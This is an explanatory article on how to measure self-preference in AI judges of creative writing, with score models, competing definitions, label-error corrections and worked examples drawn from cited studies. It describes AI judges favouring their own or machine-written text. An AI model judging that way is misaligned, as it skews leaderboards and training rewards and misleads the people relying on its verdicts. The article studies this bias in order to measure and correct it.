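# Measuring self-preference in AI judges of creative writing when there is no true quality score

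## Why an AI judge's liking for its own story proves little

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all write stories and poems. Researchers and companies also use language models to grade such writing, because human readers are slow and expensive. A model used this way is called a judge, and it either scores texts or chooses the better of two. When a judge grades a story it wrote itself, it often rates the story highly. Self-preference is the part of that high rating that goes beyond what some stated standard of comparison would justify. It is hard to measure in creative writing because nobody knows what score the story deserved.

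### How a model judges fiction

In the simplest format, the judge reads one story and fills in a rubric, a list of qualities with a scale for each. *LLM Review* (2026), for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each science fiction story from 0 to 5 on five aspects, such as character depth and world-building. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer rubric to train a small model to write long stories. A story can gain up to 100 points for six broad qualities and lose up to 151 for ten kinds of fault, from stock phrases to overwrought language.

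A rubric score depends on judge severity, which is how high or low a judge tends to score regardless of who wrote the text. Some judges often give eights, and others rarely do. *UniCreative* (2026) points out that an "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and prefers the other common format, where the judge sees two stories on the same prompt and picks the better one. Severity doesn't affect that choice, because a harsh judge is harsh to both stories. But many judges show position bias, a tendency to choose the story shown first, or the one shown second, so swapping the order can change the verdict.

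In both formats the judging is usually blind, but only in the sense that the judge sees no label saying who wrote each text. The prose itself can still reveal the author.

Leaderboards rank models by these verdicts, and sometimes the judge is one of the models being ranked. For one of their rankings, Rajendhran and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare stories by human authors and fourteen models, including itself. Gemini 3 Flash placed sixth, 50 rating points ahead of the next model, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 57% of direct contests. This result isn't evidence for or against self-preference, because an impartial judge might have put it ninth or fourth.

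Judges' verdicts also serve as training rewards. In *POLARIS*, a small model writes five stories for a prompt, Gemini 3 Flash scores them, and the training update pushes the small model towards the stories that scored well. If the judge favors its own style, the small model will tend to learn that style.

Self-preference can also matter when a judge chooses among drafts. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) includes a creative-writing experiment in which GPT-4.1 is both the writer and the scorer. A fixed bonus for its own work would do no harm there, because adding half a point to every draft leaves the same draft on top. Self-preference does damage when the bonus varies, with the most typical drafts gaining most, or when the pool mixes several writers. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a mixed pool, asking them to find the story that people preferred out of four. GPT-4o,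 the best of the existing models, succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. But GPT-4o had also written some of the candidates, and we can't tell from the accuracy figure how many of its misses were votes for its own stories and how many were ordinary differences of taste.

### What a maths answer has and a story lacks

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. They had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual questions and programming, then looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

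On a set of 500 maths problems, when their largest Qwen model chose its own answer in these cases, that answer was correct about 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Without the answer key, we would know only that the model preferred its own answer in 55% of all comparisons, and we couldn't infer either of these results from that.

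The nearest thing to an answer key for a story is a human label, a record of which text readers preferred or how they rated it. Readers don't broadly agree about machine-written fiction, so these labels aren't an adequate substitute for an answer key.

For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas collected stories of about five sentences from 60 people and 60 language models. Raters were not told whether a person or a model wrote each story. The table gives the average creativity ratings on a five-point scale.

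| Who rated | Human stories | AI stories | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two expert raters | 3.58 | 2.33 | −1.25 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | +1.19 |
| Three AI judges, averaged | 2.41 | 4.26 | +1.85 |

Suppose we wanted to know how far the AI judges overrated AI stories. Against the lay readers the excess is about 0.66 points. Against the experts it is 3.10, nearly five times as much, from the same verdicts on the same kind of story. (This is machine-text preference, favour for machine-written over human-written text whichever model wrote it, and not self-preference proper. The arithmetic would be the same for either.)

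The two experts were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, not critics or editors, though they agreed with each other well. Lay readers and AI judges both gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words. The number of distinct words made little difference to the experts' ratings, which were higher for stories whose content differed from everyone else's.

A larger experiment with better-qualified experts found the same split. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed readers pairs of short excerpts, one by a graduate of a creative writing programme and one by an AI, both imitating the same well-known author. When judging writing quality, the 28 readers with the same training had odds of choosing the AI excerpt 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. For the 516 college-educated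 general readers, the ratio was 1.82, a clear preference for the AI. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

The expert verdict on machine prose also depends on how the prose was produced. When the experimenters trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the trained readers switched to preferring the AI text (1.87), and the general readers preferred it by much more (5.42). A human label collected for one way of producing stories may be wrong for another.

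Even one reader can favor different stories depending on the question. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) paired ten winning entries from a flash fiction competition with GPT-4o stories on the same premises, and asked 101 people which story in each pair they enjoyed more and which was kitschier. They enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of the ratings and found it kitschier in 59.5%. The kitsch figure rose to 85% among readers who took kitsch to mean sentimental or emotionally manipulative content. An AI judge that picks the AI story here agrees with readers about enjoyment but may disagree with them about artistic quality.

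Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue against treating this variation as noise and averaging it away, and their evidence is fairly persuasive. They modelled the preferences of 101 individual readers across five collections of stories and found two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, cared about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared about how themes develop and how feeling rises and falls. An average over both describes neither group's taste. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, likewise advise against pursuing a single benchmark of "narrative quality".

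### Seventy pairs out of a hundred

Suppose a judge and a rival model both write a story for each of the same hundred prompts. The judge then reads each pair blind and picks its own story 70 times. Allowing for sampling error, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the preference, but the result doesn't show what does.

An AI judge may prefer its own story because the story is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. If seventy out of a hundred suitable readers would have made the same choices, the judge's preference needs no correction.

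Perhaps the two sets of stories are equally good, and the judge favours its own because something in its processing responds to a text being its own work. Blind judging doesn't rule this out, since a model may be able to detect its own prose without a label.

An AI judge may also favour its own stories because it rewards a style that it happens to write in. Suppose it gives higher scores to stories with long descriptive sentences and a hopeful last line. If its own stories usually have these features, they will win, but another writer's story with the same features would win just as easily. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation of this kind for an AI judge that favoured AI stories over human ones in strictly blind conditions. The result may be just as unfair on a leaderboard, but it would need a different remedy, because hiding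 authorship more thoroughly would not help.

Guessing alone can't make a judge choose its own story 70% of the time, but it can make an unbiased judge with that rate look biased. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, the judge can tell the stories apart on 40, and its own is better on all of them. On the other 60 it guesses, choosing its own story half the time, so it chooses itself 70 times in total. Among the 60 guesses, it will also have chosen itself in about half the pairs where readers slightly preferred the rival. That looks like bias, but it results from chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* argues that much reported self-preference is an artefact, and suggests the judge's uncertainty as a source.

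Position bias is the easiest possible explanation to overlook. If the experimenter always put the judge's own story first, a judge that had no preference among the stories but chose the first one 70% of the time would choose its own story 70% of the time.

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and some can offset others. The judge's stories could be worse than the rival's, so that readers would pick them only 45 times in 100, with favour and style adding the other 25 wins. A 70% win rate therefore doesn't set a minimum or maximum for self-preference.

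### One judge, too many unknowns

A simple model of a score makes the problem exact. In words:

score = judge severity + text quality + an extra term for this judge with this writer + noise

In symbols, let *j* stand for the judge, *w* for the model that wrote the text, and *p* for the prompt:

$$S_{jwp} = a_j + q_{wp} + b_{jw} + e_{jwp}$$

Here $a_j$ is how high judge *j* generally scores, and $q_{wp}$ is the quality of the story that *w* wrote for prompt *p*, by a chosen standard such as expert or lay readers' ratings. The term $b_{jw}$ is how much judge *j* adds or subtracts for writer *w* beyond that quality, and $e_{jwp}$ is random variation that would change if the judging were repeated. When the judge scores its own work, *w* equals *j* and the term $b_{jw}$ becomes $b_{jj}$. Self-preference will show up in $b_{jj}$, but so will a taste for a style that the judge shares with its own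 stories, so even a perfect estimate of $b_{jj}$ would not identify the cause.

Now let judge *j* score many of its own stories and many by another writer, *w*, and subtract the averages. The result is the raw self-gap, the judge's average for its own texts minus its average for others' texts, with no correction. Severity appears in both averages and cancels. With enough stories the noise shrinks towards zero. What remains, writing $\bar q$ for average quality, is:

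$$\text{raw self-gap} = (\bar q_j - \bar q_w) + (b_{jj} - b_{jw})$$

The equation has one measured number, the gap in scores, and two unknowns, the difference in quality and the judge's extra favour. Suppose the gap is 0.8 points. The judge's stories may be 0.8 points better with no extra favour, equally good with 0.8 points of favour, or half a point worse with 1.3 points of favour. All three would produce the same average scores from this judge, because any amount taken from the quality term can be added to the favour term without changing their sum.

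Adding more writers or prompts doesn't help. With ten writers, one judge supplies ten averages, but the model has twenty-one unknowns (ten qualities, ten extra terms and one severity). More prompts only reduce the noise in those averages.

Pairwise choices have the same problem. In the standard statistical model for them, the log-odds that the judge picks its own story equal the right-hand side of the equation above, on a different scale, plus or minus a term for position. A 70% win rate is a log-odds of about 0.85. Balancing the order of the stories removes most of the position term, but working out how much of the 0.85 is quality and how much is favour requires another method.

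The model is a simplification. It treats the extra term as the same for every prompt, and it ignores the top of the scale, where a judge that already gives AI stories 4.26 out of 5 has little room left to show favour. Still, it shows that a claim of self-preference needs an estimate of quality from outside the judge under test. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically score their own outputs higher and also favour texts by models from their own family (family preference). To assess that finding, a reader needs to know which human readers or other judges the estimate of quality came from, because they have tastes of their own.

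## Choosing what to count as unfair self-preference

The same verdicts can make a judge look biased for or against itself, depending on what the experimenter calculates from them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answer above a competing one 93.7% of the time. It ranked its answers 2.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked them, but scored them 0.75 points lower than those judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5.

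Judge severity probably explains the odd result, since it lowers a judge's scores without changing its ranking. The 93.7% figure has a different weakness, because it doesn't separate self-preference from real superiority. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above its rivals 99.4% of the time, but the eight judges as a group also put Opus first by a wide margin. Comparing ranks is imperfect too, since an answer that all the other judges already place second can rise only one place. All of this would apply equally to stories.

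### Six quantities for one judge

Imagine a judge that scores stories out of ten. It gives its own stories 8.0 on average and a rival model's stories 7.0. An experimenter could report any of these quantities:

- The *raw self-gap* is the uncorrected difference between these two averages, here 1.0. Does the judge score its own texts higher?
- The *excess over human readers* is the raw self-gap minus the same gap in readers' ratings. If readers give the two sets of stories 6.4 and 6.0, their gap is 0.4 and the excess is 0.6. Does the judge favour its own texts more than these readers do?
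- The *excess over other judges of the same text* puts other AI judges in the readers' place. Say they give the two sets 7.2 and 6.5. Our judge scores its own stories 0.8 above them, but it scores the rival's stories 0.5 above them too, so 0.5 is general leniency and the excess is 0.3. Does the judge favour its own texts more than other models do?
- The *own-choice rate at equal quality* comes from equal-quality pairs, which are two texts on the same prompt that a chosen yardstick cannot tell apart. Perhaps the judge picks its own text in 60 pairs out of 100. Does it lean towards itself when the yardstick gives it no reason to?
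- The *excess over a stand-in text* needs another model's text with the same standing as the judge's own, for example a story that readers also placed below the rival's. If the judge picks its own story over the rival's 60% of the time, and the stand-in over the rival's 56% of the time, the excess is 4 points. Would the judge have treated somebody else's comparable text as well?
- The *label shift* is the change in score when the text stays the same and the authorship label changes. A story might get 8.1 with a label calling it the judge's own and 7.6 with a label crediting another model, a shift of 0.5. Does stated authorship affect the verdict?

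All six numbers could be correct for the same judge, because they hold different things fixed.

When human readers are the baseline, the main problem is that a judge may be harsher or more lenient than they are. *Play Favorites* criticises studies that only compare a judge's scores for its own texts with people's scores for those texts, since any lenient judge would seem to favour itself. Subtracting one gap from another, as above, avoids this. The researchers also excluded prompts they considered too subjective, such as a request for a joke, which matters for anyone applying their method to fiction.

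Other AI judges cost much less than human readers, but they may share the biases of the judge being tested. If that judge and the other models all overrate machine-written prose by one point, the error cancels out when their scores are compared.

The neutral value of the own-choice rate isn't always 50%. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a choice only if the judge picks its own text in both orders. A judge with no favourite whose choice changes with the order on half the pairs would then pick its own text 25% of the time, so a rate of 40% would be a sign of favour.

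### Own model, own family, any machine

Besides a quantity, a measurement needs two groups of texts to compare. Researchers have used the name self-preference, or something close to it, for four different contrasts:

- the judge's own text against another model's
- texts from the judge's own model family against texts from other families
- machine-written text against human-written text
- text labelled as the judge's own against text labelled as another's

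It's easy to measure one of these and report another. Suppose readers rate four stories equally. A judge gives 8.0 to its own, 7.9 to one by a sibling model, 7.8 to one by another company's model and 6.2 to one by a person. Its own story beats the average of the other three by 0.7 points, which looks like strong self-preference, but it beats the other company's story by only 0.2. Most of the 0.7 comes from the low score for the human story. A definition like the one in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) allows the rivals to be "other LMs or humans", so results can mix the two comparisons unless the experimenter reports them separately.

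*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* describes a "self-preference bias" that is really a preference for machine-written text. Its AI judge rated 100 stories by people and 100 by five different models. The judge gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity, so on that quality it can't have rated its own work above another model's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) separates the two preferences and finds that models share a large preference for machine-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

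Family preference can also be mislabeled as self-preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "self-preference delta" measures how much more often a judge chooses its own family's output than the other judges do. The delta was 3.8 points for a Gemma judge and −2.8 for a Qwen judge, but these large judges were assessing smaller models from their families, not their own work. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Who Judges Matters* and found extra support of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in all four families they tested. They noted that this was not ordinary self-preference because no judge saw its own text.

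The opposite mistake is to include a judge's own text in the family figure. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, close to the 1.22 places for a judge's own answer. But one of those two answers was always the judge's own, so, as the researchers acknowledge, we can't tell from the similar figures whether judges favor a sibling model's answer as much as their own. *Play Favorites* avoids the problem by giving family preference its own term and leaving the judge's own texts out of that term.

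The contrast between labels is a different kind of measure because it need not depend on who actually wrote the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, showed judges their own work and other models' work, each under both a true and a false label. The labels read only "your own selection" or "another language model". A label naming the model would have introduced the effect of its reputation, since a judge may favor a well-known rival.

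### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

To separate deserved from undeserved votes on their checkable tasks, Chen and colleagues defined two measurements, which they call legitimate and harmful self-preference.

The eleven judges came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and ranged in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The seven rivals ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Besides the maths problems, the tasks were 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and a set of programming exercises. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. If it picked different answers in the two orders, that also counted as a tie.

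Both measures use only pairs with exactly one correct answer. Legitimate self-preference is the share of the judge's votes for its own answers where its answer was correct. Harmful self-preference is the share of pairs where the judge's answer was wrong but it voted for that answer anyway.

Both figures can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose that in 100 such pairs the judge's own answer is right 90 times and wrong 10 times, and the judge votes for itself in 85 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. Then 91% of its votes for itself are legitimate (85 of 93), and its harmful rate is 80% (8 of 10). The real results for a large judge are similar.

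| Judge and task | Chose itself, all pairs | Legitimate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, facts | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, programming | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 22.9% | 61.2% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 7.7% | 48.5% | 65.4% |

Across the eleven judges, the better a model did at a task, the more often it chose its own answer (correlations between 0.77 and 0.82), and most of this preference was deserved. On maths and facts, the better models were also more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong, although they were wrong less often.

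I would not rely heavily on the 86% figure, which is an unweighted average over seven rivals. The Qwen judge chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A 72-billion-parameter model seldom fails a problem that a one-billion-parameter model solves, so some of those 100% rates probably rest on very few cases. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the maths test, it had only 20 cases for this judge.

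The harmful rate may also count ordinary mistakes as self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, and would then choose many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. Chen and colleagues found that letting a smaller Qwen judge write out its reasoning first cut its harmful rate on maths from 57% to 19%. Mistakes explain that result at least as well as self-preference does. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses stand-in texts to distinguish the two.

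Chen and colleagues' filter fails for stories. They drop the pairs in which both answers are correct, because a choice between them would depend on style. The choice between two competent stories nearly always depends on style, or on something else that nobody can check, so the filter would remove almost the whole dataset. Researchers could still measure the raw rate at which a judge chooses its own writing, but not the legitimate and harmful rates, because both depend on knowing which answer deserved to win.

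An experimenter can use readers' choices instead of an answer key. A "harmful" vote is then one where the judge chose its own story but readers preferred the other. This is useful, but it is a weaker claim than one based on an answer key, because a story that loses by three readers to two might win with five different readers. Trained and general readers can also prefer different stories, so the same vote can be harmful by one group's standard and legitimate by the other's. A report should say whose standard it used whenever it calls a vote harmful or legitimate.

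The two kinds of vote are still worth counting separately, because they can cancel out in a total. Suppose readers prefer the judge's story in 60 pairs out of 100, and the judge chooses its own story in 50 of those pairs and in 10 of the other 40. The judge looks perfectly calibrated because it also chose itself 60 times, even though it disagreed with readers on 20 pairs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* calls the 10 undeserved wins unearned credit and the 10 missed wins unrecognised merit.

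Chen and colleagues expect the patterns they found to carry over to subjective work, since the likely causes lie in the models rather than the tasks. That is a reason to suspect harmful self-preference in fiction, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. They also point out that subjective tasks often have checkable parts. A story may exceed a word limit, leave out a required character, or bring a dead character back without explanation. A judge that overlooks such faults in its own stories but penalises them in others' is showing harmful self-preference. Checking for this doesn't require a theory of literary quality, but it also doesn't test how the judge treats the things readers care about most.

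### The judge that likes terse prose

Suppose a model likes terse prose, so it writes terse stories and, when judging a contest, prefers them to a rival's lush ones. Is it biased towards itself?

One view is that a judge can fairly favor its own stories if it does so because of their style. A judge that prefers terse prose would score a terse story by anyone else just as highly, and would mark down a lush story of its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) makes this argument by comparing models to people: a model may write in a style because it considers that style good, as a person might imitate an admired author, and its real preference would then be for the style. Similarly, a novelist on a prize jury has usually tried to write the kind of book they think is good, so it would be strange if their own books did badly by their own criteria. Every judge needs some taste,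 and applying it consistently to all entrants seems to be what fairness requires.

The other answer is to judge fairness by the contest's result, even if the judge's preference is sincere. Suppose readers like a terse model and a lush model equally, so a fair ranking would be a tie. The terse model, acting as judge, gives itself 70% of the wins. If the lush model were the judge, the order would reverse, so the ranking depends on which model judges. The effect may not be small. Awuni and colleagues compared panels in which one judge came from the same model family as a candidate with a panel whose families were balanced, and 18.5% of the pairwise results changed.

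A judge with the same taste as the terse judge, but no stories in the contest, would distort the ranking in the same way. A defender of the terse judge can therefore argue that the fault is bad (or at least unrepresentative) taste rather than self-preference. I think this is right about the mechanism, but people worry about judges in their own contests because of who benefits. An outside judge's odd taste could help any entrant, but when a model writes to its own taste and then judges, the error predictably benefits that model and the company that sells it.

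Both sides assume that models like what they write, but they may not. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tracked how models' writing and judging changed during training. Their stories became much more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories as judges hardly increased. (The trained judges also failed a basic competence check when asked which story was more creative, so their preferences may be hard to interpret.) Chae and colleagues tested models without using prose. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored the selections blind. The selections were distinctive, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made one about half the time, against 10% by chance. If models liked what they would have chosen, they should have scored their own selections higher. Among the eight judges that could tell good selections from bad, the average extra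 score was about zero after adjusting for how harshly each judge scored and how good each model's selections were, although individual judges varied a lot.

When a shared taste exists, whether it counts as self-preference depends on the comparison. The terse judge favors its own stories more than readers who like both styles equally do, but no more than it favors equally terse stand-ins. Both results are correct. The second comparison works only if the stand-ins really are terse, and a stand-in chosen just because it lost to the same rival might be lush.

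Some corrections for style don't remove a shared taste. To cancel general preferences such as style, Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline taken from pairs of texts by other models. In those pairs, a preference for terse prose helps one text as much as it hurts the other, so it averages out of the baseline but remains in the judge's rate of choosing its own texts.

### Which definition for which purpose

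For a leaderboard, taste that the AI judges share should count as unfair self-preference if readers don't share it. The ranking is meant to reflect what readers would prefer, so each judge has to be compared with the readers the leaderboard claims to serve. If there is no money to pay readers, a substitute is to measure how much more a judge favors its own writing than other judges do. That result should be reported with the caveat that it leaves out any taste the judges have in common.

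A judge used as a training reward should be held to the same standard, but the test needs a different comparison. The judge may not have written any of the stories it scores, as when a large model rewards a small one. The test should therefore check whether the judge overrates stories that resemble its own, which fits the broader definition of self-preference that Chen and colleagues mention but do not use. Measuring the average bonus these stories receive is not enough, because a bonus harms training only if it varies from draft to draft.

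A study of self-recognition should remove the effect of shared taste, so the stand-in should match the judge's own text in style as well as in standing. The judging should also be blind. A label shift is worth measuring separately, because a judge might raise its score for any story labelled as its own and still be unable to recognise its own work without the label.

| Purpose | Definition to use | Texts to compare | Does shared taste count? |
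|---|---|---|---|
| Fair leaderboard | Excess over human readers, using the readers the leaderboard is for | Judge's own texts and rival models' texts | Yes |
| Training reward | Excess over human readers, measured draft by draft | Drafts that resemble the judge's writing and drafts that don't | Yes |
| Study of self-recognition | Excess over a stand-in text in the same style, with blind judging | Judge's own texts and matched texts by other models | No |
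| Study of reactions to stated authorship | Label shift | The same text under "own" and "other" labels | No |

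## Comparing the judge with human readers

To learn whether a judge overrates its own stories by readers' standards, an experimenter has to ask readers about the same stories. The usual test works with pairs:

1. The judge and one or more rival models write stories for the same prompts.
2. Human readers see each pair in random order, with no authorship labels, and choose the better story.
3. The judge reads the same pairs, also blind, once in each order.
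4. The experimenter splits the pairs by the readers' choice and works out how often the judge agreed with them in each group.

A judge with odd taste will often disagree with readers, but about equally often whether they chose its own story or the rival's. If the judge favours itself, it will agree with readers more often when they chose its story.

The readers also have to be blind to who wrote each text, because knowing that an AI wrote it can change what they think of it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) did not tell readers which excerpts came from an AI. They also asked readers to defend each choice in two to five sentences, citing snippets as evidence, which makes it harder to choose without reading.

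### A metric from fairness research

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a single number. Call the two texts in a pair $y_0$ and $y_1$. Let $Y$ be the index (0 or 1) of the text that humans preferred, $Y'$ the index of the text that the judge preferred, and $S$ the index of the text that the judge wrote. Then:

$$\text{Bias} = P(Y'=1 \mid S=1, Y=1) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=0, Y=1)$$

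Humans preferred $y_1$ in both terms. The judge wrote $y_1$ in the first term, which is therefore its rate of agreement with humans when they chose its text. The rival wrote $y_1$ in the second term, which is the judge's rate of agreement when humans chose the rival's text. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. One minus the second term is the harmful rate of Chen and colleagues, with human choices in place of an answer key.

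The metric adapts a fairness rule called equal opportunity. The rule would require a bank's lending model to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group.

Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a public collection of 33,000 conversations with human verdicts on pairs of model answers. The conversations were open-ended chats, not a test of fiction writing. The eight judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and six small open models of the same period, so the results are dated. The researchers averaged the probability that each judge gave to each answer over the two orders of presentation.

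GPT-4 had the largest bias, 0.520. The counts behind it were:

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 94% |
| Humans preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 42% |

Two other judges, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, also showed a clear bias towards themselves. The rest scored nearer zero, and three (oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers. In one typical case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects and then gave its list, while GPT-3.5 Turbo just gave the list. Humans preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues attribute the bias to judges favouring text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

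### How wrong labels look like bias

The metric treats the human choice as correct. For stories, "correct" can only mean the choice that most readers of the relevant kind would make, and any single reader will sometimes choose differently. These errors don't cancel out, and they can make an impartial judge look biased.

Suppose a judge's own story is better in 70% of pairs, human labels are right 75% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time, whoever wrote the better story. Suppose also that the readers' mistakes and the judge's are unrelated. In 1,000 pairs we would expect:

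| | Readers chose the judge's story | Readers chose the rival's story |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's story is better (700 pairs) | 525 | 175 |
| Rival's story is better (300 pairs) | 75 | 225 |
| All pairs | 600 | 400 |
| Judge makes the same choice as readers | 435 | 215 |
| Agreement | 72.5% | 53.8% |

In the first column, the judge correctly chooses its own story in 80% of the 525 pairs (420) and wrongly chooses it in 20% of the 75 (15), which makes 435. In the second column, it correctly chooses the rival's story in 80% of the 225 pairs (180) and wrongly chooses it in 20% of the 175 (35), which makes 215. The metric gives a bias of 19 points for a judge that has none.

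This happens because wrong labels are much more common in the second column. Readers were mistaken in 75 of the 600 cases (12.5%) where they chose the judge's story, and in 175 of the 400 (44%) where they chose the rival's. A good judge will often disagree with the mistaken labels in the second column, and the metric counts each disagreement as self-preference.

The size and direction of the false bias depend on how well the judge writes. If its stories were better in half the pairs, agreement would be 65% in both columns and there would be no false bias. If they were better in only 30%, the judge would seem to undervalue its own stories by 19 points. Label error alone therefore tends to make judges appear to overrate their own stories when they write well and underrate them when they write poorly.

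This could account for much of the GPT-4 result. Humans preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012, or 90%. That is a small difference for a judge with a bias of 0.520. An impartial judge would produce all four counts if GPT-4's answer were really better in 94% of pairs, human labels were right 92% of the time, and GPT-4's verdicts were right 95% of the time. These figures are plausible, since GPT-4's rivals included models as weak as dolly.

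The fit doesn't prove that GPT-4 was impartial. It uses three adjustable numbers to match only three independent proportions in the table, and a mixture of label error and real favour could match them too. Label error should also have given GPT-3.5 Turbo a noticeable positive score, because it was a stronger writer than most of the eight, but its score was fairly close to zero. Still, we can't take 0.520 as the size of GPT-4's favour for itself.

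### Reducing and correcting label error

The most direct remedy is to have several people read each pair and use the majority's choice. The next table continues the example above, with readers who are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently.

| Readers per pair | Majority is right | Agreement, own story chosen | Agreement, rival's story chosen | False bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
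| 1 | 75% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 19 points |
| 3 | 84% | 75.6% | 61.9% | 14 points |
| 5 | 90% | 77.2% | 67.3% | 10 points |
| 9 | 95% | 78.7% | 73.6% | 5 points |

Real readers will do worse than this because some pairs are close, and readers split almost evenly on them no matter how many are asked. Dropping those pairs leaves only the easy ones, where a judge has the least opportunity to favour its own writing.

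A second remedy is to estimate the error rate and correct for it. This needs at least two readers per pair, because the estimate comes from how often they agree. Two readers who are each right 75% of the time will both be right in 56.25% of pairs and both wrong in 6.25%, so they will agree in 62.5%. An experimenter who finds 62.5% agreement can therefore infer that each reader is right 75% of the time.

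Single readers chose the judge's story in 60% of pairs. If $q$ is the share of pairs in which the judge's story is really better, then $0.75q + 0.25(1-q) = 0.60$, so $q = 0.70$. We can use this value to work out how many labels are wrong in each column.

Now let $u$ be the chance that the judge chooses its own story when that story is better, and $v$ the chance that it chooses the rival's story when the rival's is better. The two agreement rates become:

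$$0.725 = 0.875\,u + 0.125\,(1-v)$$

$$0.5375 = 0.5625\,v + 0.4375\,(1-u)$$

The solution is $u = v = 0.8$, so the 19 points disappear. If the judge favoured itself, $u$ would be higher than $v$.

The correction assumes that readers' errors are independent and equally likely whichever story is better. If many readers are misled by the same gimmicky twist, they will agree with each other more than they would if their errors were independent, and the correction will be too small. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With readers who are right 75% of the time, an error of one point in the 60% becomes two points in the 70%, and the increase is larger when readers are less reliable.

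A report should include how many people read each pair and how well they agreed, both as a raw percentage and after correcting for chance, because the two can differ widely. In *Play Favorites*, three trained raters all gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance averaged 0.28. Most of the texts were good and got similar scores, so the raters would often have matched by chance.

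The number of readers in a study can also overstate the strength of its human evidence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used three volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs, to test whether AI judges' liking for text with headings and bullet points was a bias or a fair response to readability. One volunteer chose "Response 1" every time, with the same confidence, so only two volunteers' verdicts were usable. They chose the formatted text 57% of the time, and four of the five AI judges exceeded that by 17 to 40 points. The larger gaps are convincing, but with 60 verdicts on 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points in either direction.

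### When readers give scores instead of choices

Scores need a different method, because judge severity affects them. *Play Favorites* uses regression, which predicts the judge's score for a text from the human score and a few other facts. Leaving out the term for which quality is being scored, the equation is:

$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j \cdot \text{human score} + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own} + \lambda \cdot \text{family} + \text{error}$$

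Here $\alpha$ is a common starting level, $\delta_j$ is how severe or lenient judge *j* is, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the extra score that a judge gives its own text over another text with the same human score. The family term is the corresponding extra score for texts written by the judge's sibling models.

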